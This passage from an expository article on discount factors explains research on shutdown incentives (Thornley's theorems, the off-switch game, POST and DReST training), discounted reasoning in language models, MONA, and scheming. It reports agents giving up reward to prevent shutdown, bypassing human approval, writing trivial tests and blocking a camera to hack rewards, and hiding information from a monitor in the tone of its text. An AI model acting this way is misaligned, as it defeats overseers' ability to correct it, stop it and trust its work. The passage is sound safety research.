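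The proof compares the agent's ordinary life with one in which it is shut down just before the later step. The agent prefers a life with the first trade to its ordinary life, so if it likes its ordinary life at least as much as the shutdown, it also prefers the life with the first trade to the shutdown. If it likes the shutdown more than its ordinary life, it also prefers the shutdown to a life with the second trade, which it likes less than its ordinary life. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases applies.

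For an agent with a constant discount factor and a gap of $d$ steps, both conditions for patience hold when $k$ and $l$ exceed $1/\gamma^d$. To keep a gain of 100 ten steps ahead, the agent would therefore sacrifice almost 35 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 90 at 0.99 and 99 at 0.999. Such sacrifices can matter even when an agent isn't very patient. Thornley considers an agent that would rather discover 101 facts on the second step than 50 on the first, which requires only $\gamma > 0.495$. If this agent is indifferent between stopping now and stopping one step later with no further discoveries, it would give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown on the second step.

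The theorem describes how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere with shutdown, but not whether it can find a way to do so or how much it would have to sacrifice. Designers could also train agents to dislike tampering itself. Thornley doubts they could be sure of success, since an agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering it encountered in training, and a large enough gain could outweigh its aversion. A more patient agent would spend more effort looking for new methods.

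### When patience makes an agent ask first

Patience can also make an agent defer to people. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, so acting immediately is worth 0.4. The agent can instead ask a human who knows whether the action is good, but the answer takes $k$ steps. The agent then acts only in the good case, so asking is worth $0.7\gamma^k$. It asks if

$$\gamma^k > \tfrac47.$$

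For $k = 10$, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.946. The agent would wait at most 5 steps for an answer at $\gamma = 0.9$, 55 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, and 559 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$.

In this example, the human's refusal costs the agent nothing except the bad action. Suppose instead that the human shuts the agent down after refusing, and that the agent would otherwise have continued to earn 0.005 per step from other work. Asking now has an extra cost of $0.3\times0.005\,\gamma^{k+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $k = 10$, the agent's choice changes twice as $\gamma$ rises:

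| Discount factor | Gain from a better decision | Loss from possible shutdown | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.005 | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.13 | Asks |
| 0.999 | 0.29 | 1.48 | Acts without asking |

The agent asks for approval only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is between about 0.95 and 0.995. Below that range it is too impatient to wait, and above it the possible loss of future reward matters more than avoiding one bad action. An agent's willingness to wait for approval is therefore poor evidence that it would accept shutdown.

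### Deferring to a human who knows less

The first version of the asking example, with no delay, is a case of the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. Deferring is worth 0.7, acting 0.4 and switching off nothing, so the AI defers. In general, an AI that is unsure whether its action is good or bad always does best to defer, but this conclusion needs several assumptions:

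- The AI and the human want the same outcome.
- The human is rational and knows everything relevant that the AI knows.
- The human's decision costs nothing.
- The game has only one round.

The discount factor doesn't affect the game, because the human answers immediately and the AI has no later rewards to lose. The asking example adds a penalty for getting an answer, and the version with possible shutdown also adds later rewards.

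Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one of their examples, an AI helps a human to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows whether the program for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

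| Operating system | Payoff with legacy program | Payoff with modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the program gives a payoff of 0. If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The AI therefore does best to bypass the human on legacy programs, even though both want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational.

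If the human knows everything the AI knows, it is still optimal for the AI to always defer. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information, or giving the AI less, makes the AI defer less. Limited communication between the human and the AI can have the same effect.

Full communication lets the human decide alone, and waiting for it is worthwhile if the agent is patient enough. If the AI in the file example could tell the human which program it has, the human would approve only compatible programs, giving an expected payoff of 2. If communicating delays the payoff by $k$ steps, it is worthwhile when $2\gamma^k > 1.75$. For $k = 10$, this means $\gamma > 0.987$.

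### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems leave out how a shutdown request can change what an agent prefers. An AI may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, just as a dog may prefer to keep something unpleasant in its mouth until its owner tells it to drop it. The request is evidence that continuing may cause harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes may be unwilling to defy it, even if it would otherwise be willing to tamper with the shutdown button. Thornley's conclusions would then need the further premise that agents will be badly mistaken about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down, and the premise would have to hold even after an emphatic warning to support that claim.

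The effect of a shutdown request can depend on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and comes to believe, because of the request, that continuing has a 1% chance of causing a single loss on the next step. It accepts shutdown only if the loss exceeds $100/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the harm would instead reduce its reward on every later step, any agent with $\gamma$ above zero accepts shutdown once the reduction exceeds 100 per step. A more patient agent gives more weight to both its future earnings and the lasting harm, so the two effects cancel. Thorstad's argument therefore works for patient agents if their rewards reflect lasting harm to people.

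That condition is demanding, and Thornley's proposals are meant for agents that fail to meet it. Thornley and colleagues object that agents which treat requests as evidence about their goal must already have the goal of satisfying the user, and giving them that goal seems to require solving the alignment problem. Thorstad replies to a similar argument that an agent can fall far short of perfect alignment and still stop when told that it is about to cause a catastrophe. The dispute is partly empirical, because it depends on how reliably training produces enough concern for human wishes, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's examples can settle that.

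### Making agents impatient

Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the incentive to resist shutdown, and a myopic agent would give up no immediate reward to protect its future. Suppose an agent must give up one step's reward to tamper with the shutdown button. It will refuse to do this to remove a 10% risk of shutdown if $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which requires $\gamma$ below about 0.909. But in the earlier workshop example, an agent this impatient would build a machine that doubles its income only if the work took no more than seven steps. Thornley considers impatience a promising approach but notes the same trade-off. Making agents more useful means making them more patient, and more patient agents will give up more reward to influence the button.

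A low discount factor also fails to discourage shutdown avoidance when a large reward is close. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ expects a reward of 1,000 in two steps, it would give up as much as 25 in immediate reward to remove a 10% risk of shutdown before then. That is more than the 9.9 that the agent with a steady reward of 1 per step would give up at $\gamma = 0.99$. If a cut-off horizon that includes the 1,000 replaces discounting, the limit rises to 100. To rely on impatience, designers would have to ensure that the agent always loses more reward by tampering than it stands to gain.

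With a fixed end date, the incentive to avoid shutdown disappears as the end approaches, because an undiscounted agent with $n$ steps left after the present one and an income of 1 per step would pay up to $0.1n$. With a moving horizon, the incentive never disappears. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, think that a timer that makes an agent prefer shutdown after a set period would help, but that there may be no period that is both long enough to be useful and short enough to be safe.

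An impatient agent that accepts shutdown in testing might not accept it in a slightly different environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, mention heavy discounting as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown, and study when this behaviour persists. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than $N$ steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal takes fewer than $N+1$ steps on average, unless the agent "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.

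### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

Another approach keeps the agent patient but removes its preference about when it shuts down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the agent's sequence of states and actions until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths.

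"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent's preferences are incomplete. For example, it may always choose a long life with five coins over a long life with four, yet choose at random when offered either one or a short life with three coins. Such preferences violate the completeness condition in Thornley's Second and Third Theorems.

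Real agents rarely choose an exact lifespan, because their actions only affect the probabilities of different ones. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Let X and Y be two options that give positive probability to the same finite set $L$ of lifespans, and let $u_l(X)$ be the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length $l$. The agent gives each option a score $S$ by adding up these utilities over all the lifespans, and chooses X if

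$$S(X) > S(Y), \qquad \text{where } S(X) = \sum_{l\in L} u_l(X).$$

The probabilities of the lifespans don't appear in this rule. The agent behaves as if it were certain it could not affect when it shuts down.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and will live for either 1 step or 1,000. It can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce the chance of the short life from 10% to 1%. This raises its expected total from 900.1 to 989.0, so an ordinary undiscounted agent makes the trade. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds the totals for the two lifespans. The sum is $1+1{,}000 = 1{,}001$ if it keeps the reward and $0+999 = 999$ if it gives it up, so it keeps the reward.

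The same agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose the agent in the workshop will live for either 50 or 1,000 steps, and the new machine takes 100 steps to build. Keeping the old machine scores $50+1{,}000 = 1{,}050$ and building the new one scores $0+1{,}800 = 1{,}800$, so the agent builds the new machine. Designers can therefore choose $\gamma$ for the task without making the agent willing to give up reward to survive longer.

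### Training agents to be neutral

To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues use a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of short games in identical environments and can't remember the earlier ones. In game $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives a reward of

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length. The constant $\lambda$, which is 0.9 in the experiments, reduces the reward for repeating a length and has nothing to do with delay.

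With two lengths and 64 games, an agent that always chooses the same length and plays perfectly gets a total of about 19. One that chooses at random with equal probability gets about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

They tested the scheme in small grids containing coins and a button that delays the end of the game. In their main example, the game lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses both equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it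 has chosen.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The agents with ordinary rewards almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$ and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. Designers may therefore need only a rough estimate of what an agent can achieve at each length.

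In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality. Depending on the learning algorithm, they were also 11% or 18% more useful than agents with ordinary rewards, possibly because choosing at random reduced overfitting.

The more relevant test is whether an agent will give something up to influence its shutdown. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training used written choices whose outcomes were certain. In the 500 test questions, the models could make a longer life more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible lifespan. This always raised the expected score, so a model maximising it would accept the trade, but a neutral one would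 not.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after DReST | Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The models' choices shifted in the direction the theory predicts, on a kind of question they hadn't trained on. But a neutral agent should never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, and these models still gave substantial probability to doing so. Llama also became less likely to choose a longer lifespan when this improved its score at every lifespan, which suggests that it partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown at all. The models only chose between written options, so the results don't show what a capable agent would do if it could interfere with its operators.

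These experiments also don't test the effect of patience. The 2024 grids used $\gamma = 0.95$ in the main tests and $\gamma = 1$ in the tests with unequal coins, but no test compared discount factors. Other researchers have observed language models resisting shutdown in artificial settings, but the experiments that Thorstad describes in detail varied the models and their instructions, not $\gamma$.

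### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that an agent can often do more good with a longer life. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral one collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score is relative only to the best possible result in a game of the same length. With ten possible lengths and a large reward in only one of them, a neutral agent would get about a tenth as much as an ordinary one.

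Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. They defend it by arguing that an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer longer games, and that such agents may resist shutdown. Thornley also argues that agents would not choose their lifespan at random in most real decisions. Outside simple games, almost every action leaves some chance of many different lifespans, so Neutrality+ applies and the agent pursues its goals.

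This reply answers only part of the objection. Suppose the short life in the earlier example results from a failing battery instead of a shutdown by the operators, and the agent's training treats both as the end of a trajectory. The agent then refuses to pay 1 for a new battery and gives up 9% of its expected reward, although its operators would want it to replace the battery. This loss could be small if people maintain the agent and large if it has to look after itself for long periods. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the loss by training agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and testing how well the agents achieve their goals overall.

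Neutrality also leaves some dangerous behaviour possible. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of the researchers accepts that a POST agent would create other agents if this looked worthwhile at every possible lifespan. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the original wouldn't give anything up to hide them in order to delay its own shutdown, so people would probably notice the copies. But POST alone doesn't guarantee that every agent created by a POST agent would accept shutdown.

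## Training horizons and long-term planning in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can treat it as an agent in an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. In a common form of training for mathematics and programming, a checking program gives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer.

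The limit on response length acts as a cut-off horizon. A response that reaches it before giving an answer normally receives no reward, however good its reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* used limits of 786 tokens for school arithmetic, 2,048 for harder mathematics and 4,096 for a set of competition problems. It raised the arithmetic limit to 1,536 for one small model that often ran out of tokens.

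### What counts as a step

A designer can also treat a turn of conversation, or a whole task, as one step, which changes how much the same $\gamma$ discounts a later reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward 500 tokens away keeps 0.7% of its weight. If those 500 tokens make up five turns and the discount applies per turn, the reward keeps 95%. If the whole response is a single action, $\gamma$ has no effect within it.

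Designers often avoid choosing a discount rate by not discounting within a task. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a single reward at the end of each episode is standard for language models. Every token then has the same return, so the first token of a successful response gets as much credit as the last. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change a token's probability, usually to about 20%, and Redwood Research notes that this can make incentives differ slightly between tokens.

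The end of the episode is also a cut-off. Whether a program still works a month after the model wrote it affects training only if someone waits a month to give the reward or predicts the outcome beforehand.

Discounting also appears in training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. It scores each response by adding up a term for every token, then trains the model to widen the gap between the two scores. If the better responses in the data are mostly longer, the model learns to write longer responses. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, multiply the term for token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which limits how much extra length can add to a score. Their models beat ordinary DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers.

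Shao and colleagues discount later tokens for a statistical reason. Preference training changes the first few tokens most, and once a response is under way, the model already predicts the rest with high confidence. They evaluate the resulting policy at a discount factor of 1, so their $\gamma$ acts as the kind of regularisation described earlier and doesn't imply that readers care less about the end of an answer.

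### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Sometimes a designer wants the reward sooner, because every token of reasoning takes time and money. A correct answer is a goal that the model reaches after some number of tokens, so the earlier result about reaching goals applies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

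Blackwell's theorem concerns the best of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. The paper therefore proves a version for any finite set of policies, using the same argument about ties as the original proof. This version applies to deployed models that always choose the most likely token, because there are only finitely many of them. During training, however, a model samples tokens with continuously adjustable probabilities, so the set of possible policies is infinite and the finite version does not apply. The theorem also describes only the best policy in the set, which training may not find.

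How close to one does $\gamma$ have to be? Suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens with accuracy $p_1$ or in 500 tokens with a higher accuracy $p_2$. The longer response has the higher return only if

$$\gamma^{300} > \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

If the short response is 60% accurate and the long one 65%, training favours the long one only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.99973, an effective horizon of about 3,750 tokens. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the short response is worth 0.49 and the long one 0.39, so training favours the less accurate answer. As in the workshop example, smaller improvements require longer horizons. If the extra 300 tokens raise accuracy only from 64% to 65%, the effective horizon must exceed 19,000 tokens.

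The same $\gamma$ also applies to easy and hard questions. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer after 100 tokens earns 0.90 and one after 2,000 tokens earns 0.14, so the average return gives much less weight to accuracy on problems that need long solutions. For any finite set of questions, some $\gamma$ below one is high enough for all of them, but the most demanding question determines how high it must be. The paper adapts Grand-Clément and Petrik's worst-case bound to this setting, but the bound doesn't help in choosing $\gamma$ because it depends on the number of states, which here is the number of possible texts. The researchers therefore chose $\gamma$ by experiment, as described earlier.

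The reward in the experiments was

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens of reasoning. The reward for correct formatting and the tokens of the final answer were exempt from discounting. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on school arithmetic fell by about 0.5% to 1%, because models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes from a recent copy of the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason.

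The paper describes this discount as equivalent to a small penalty per token. The two are nearly the same for correct answers, because $\gamma^K \approx 1-(1-\gamma)K$. But a wrong answer earns zero at any length, so discounting does not favour shorter wrong answers, whereas a flat penalty per token does.

The table compares models trained with and without the discount. Accuracy is the percentage of problems that a model solves at the first attempt.

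| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, without → with | Tokens, without → with | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | −21% |
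| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| MINERVA | Phi-4 | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | −43% |
| MINERVA | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| OLYMPIAD | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | −14% |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons. The accuracy gains are less convincing. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's five-point gain amounts to fewer than two problems. Discounted models also sometimes got more attempts per question in training, to make up for their shorter responses. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowering $\gamma$ further kept shortening responses but eventually reduced accuracy, as the inequality above predicts.

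### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Discounted reasoning uses a $\gamma$ slightly below one. A proposal from Google DeepMind goes to the other extreme and sets it to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ on all the rewards that follow it, while MONA trains it on

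$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which those tests will grade. Thorough tests earn a reward of 1.0 and trivial ones 0.9. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training optimises the total reward, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA optimises the first action only for its own reward, which is 1.0 for thorough tests and 0.9 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The overseer can prevent the trick without recognising it, as long as trivial tests don't look better than thorough ones.

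Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if the diagram contains a path from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but stop at the current step under MONA. The agent still has an incentive to win approval it doesn't deserve, for instance by misleading the overseer about what the action will do.

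Without approval, a myopic agent would never build the better machine in the workshop, because building it brings no immediate reward. Approval fixes this by adding an estimate of future value, as planners do at the end of a short horizon, but here the overseer supplies the estimate. If approval equals the true future value under the best policy, a MONA agent behaves optimally over the whole task. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

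### Experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage. The agent given ordinary training learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. It earned more training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

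In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the text. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance didn't change, and it did about as well as an agent can without knowing nationality.

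This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information from one step to the next. It is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding, because the agent still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

The third experiment used a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode is supposed to end after one block, but it ends only if the camera detects the block falling. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in both blocks, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single block, while agents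 with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

### What approval may depend on, and what it costs

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model decided on the rewritten application, and that decision set the approval. The agent learned to slant the text so that the copy would, in effect, base its decision on nationality. If the overseer waited for the agent's own later rewards and used their sum as the approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

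Better predictions can bring back the problem even if no one observes the outcome. For example, if the overseer of the loan task relies on a prediction market, the traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 they therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most of those systems' reward hacks.

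MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Designers should therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

A compromise is to optimise over the next $M$ steps and add approval at the end. A larger $M$ usually brings more reward and more scope for reward hacking, but not always. In one small MDP that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead collects a reward of 91, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

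Redwood Research suggests a way to recover the usefulness lost under MONA, which favors agents that choose each action only to maximize that action's own return. Once training has produced such an agent, the developer could set the approval term close to zero for real tasks, so that every action's return equals the reward at the end of the task. The agent should then be as useful as an ordinarily trained one, but seizing control through a single action would be nearly impossible. However, every action's return would again depend on the final reward, which restores the incentive for multi-step hacks. The agent's actions could also be coordinated because, as Redwood Research notes, whichever action gained control of the reward could easily raise the returns of those that had helped it.

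### Whether short horizons produce short-sighted goals

MONA changes what training rewards, but a model's goals may differ from what is rewarded. A model that cares only about the current episode loses little if it is shut down afterwards, but one with goals for years into the future loses as much as the most patient agents described earlier, whatever $\gamma$ its designers used.

Models are usually expected to care only about the current episode because, as *Non-myopia stories* puts it, training doesn't reward outcomes outside it. Applying this argument requires knowing where the episode really ends. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes what designers call an episode, such as one conversation, from the period over which consequences actually affect training. If training runs from January to July, that period can't exceed six months and may be shorter, but it could still be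 longer than the designers think. Even training to predict the next token rewards a model for computing things that help with later tokens.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, a short-sighted agent should always take the 1. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy-gradient agents did so, but some Q-learning agents gave the 10 almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored all later rewards. Q-learning records the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives also tends to receive, so its estimate for giving is high, while its estimate for taking may date from days when it received nothing.

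Even if the designers get the episode right, training puts no direct pressure on a model to pursue anything beyond it, and penalises a model that sacrifices reward now for a later goal. But Carlsmith sees several ways for longer goals to arise. Goals don't naturally come with time limits, so a model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of solving it, with no deadline attached. If training never offers a choice between coins now and more coins later, the goals "get coins in this episode" and "get coins" earn the same reward. A model may also measure time in tokens or clicks, which don't correspond neatly to an episode in calendar time.

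Designers can offer the missing choice and train against the wrong answer. Carlsmith thinks this is promising while a model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model with long-term goals could choose the coins now to keep those goals from being changed. Training could also extend a model's goals more directly, because a model with long-term goals would try harder to score well. Carlsmith is less sure about this, because training makes tiny changes, and each one would have to raise the reward. Similarly, it is hard to see how slightly strengthening or weakening connections in the brain could turn someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into someone devoted to the distant future.

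A company that wants a model to maximise profit over several years can't wait years for each reward, so it might train on approval instead, rewarding actions that look profitable in the long run. Carlsmith points out that if the judgements are good enough, the highest-scoring policy may be to pursue long-run profit itself. The designers would then have deliberately given the model a goal that extends far beyond the training episode. Their judgements are also less precise than real outcomes, so the designers may fail to distinguish a model that pursues profit from one that pursues it regardless of harm to others.

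This doesn't contradict the theorem about MONA, which is a sound argument about what training encourages through the rewards that shape each action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that a model won't attempt them for other reasons. It is an empirical question whether a model trained on far-sighted approval learns to please its overseer, to follow good procedures or to pursue the long-term result.

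A model that cares only about the current episode can still act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a button that gives 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But if successive agents reason alike, either they all press and each gets −9, or none does and each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the previous agent's choice therefore doesn't press. Suppose instead that the loss of 10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know its position shouldn't press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them. Policy-gradient training discourages agents from treating their own choice as evidence about the previous agent's, because each update compares actions within an episode whose starting point is already fixed.

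### Measuring how far ahead a model cares

Short-sighted and long-term goals can produce identical behaviour in training. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as gaining influence later. To tell these goals apart, researchers need to give the model choices in which present reward and later influence conflict.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that can reveal short-sighted reward-seeking. Developers give a model real control over its own training on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will then probably not use it. A model that wants influence later should hold back, but a well-behaved model would too, so the test can't rule out long-term aims. It also works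 only if the model believes what the developers tell it. Redwood Research expects models to shift towards long-term goals when they reflect on what they want, because a goal such as "maximise current reward" gives a model no reason to preserve that goal for the future. A test early in deployment may therefore miss long-term goals that develop later.

Researchers could also ask a model to choose between sums of money at different dates. If it is indifferent between \$100 today and \$110 in 30 days, the implied discount factor is $(100/110)^{1/30} \approx 0.997$ per day. This factor is separate from the $\gamma$ used in training, which applies to tokens or turns. It may only reflect how people in the training texts talk about money, and it would be weak evidence of how the model acts when its choices affect its own reward.

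The "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, differs from all of these quantities. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. It describes ability and can grow without any change in patience. If a model has a 0.1% chance per minute of making a fatal mistake, it completes tasks of 693 minutes half the time. Halving the error rate doubles that to 1,386 minutes, even if $\gamma$ and the model's goals stay the same. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$ could fail within minutes if its skills were poor. A MONA agent trained with excellent approval could complete tasks of thousands of steps, even though training optimised each step separately.
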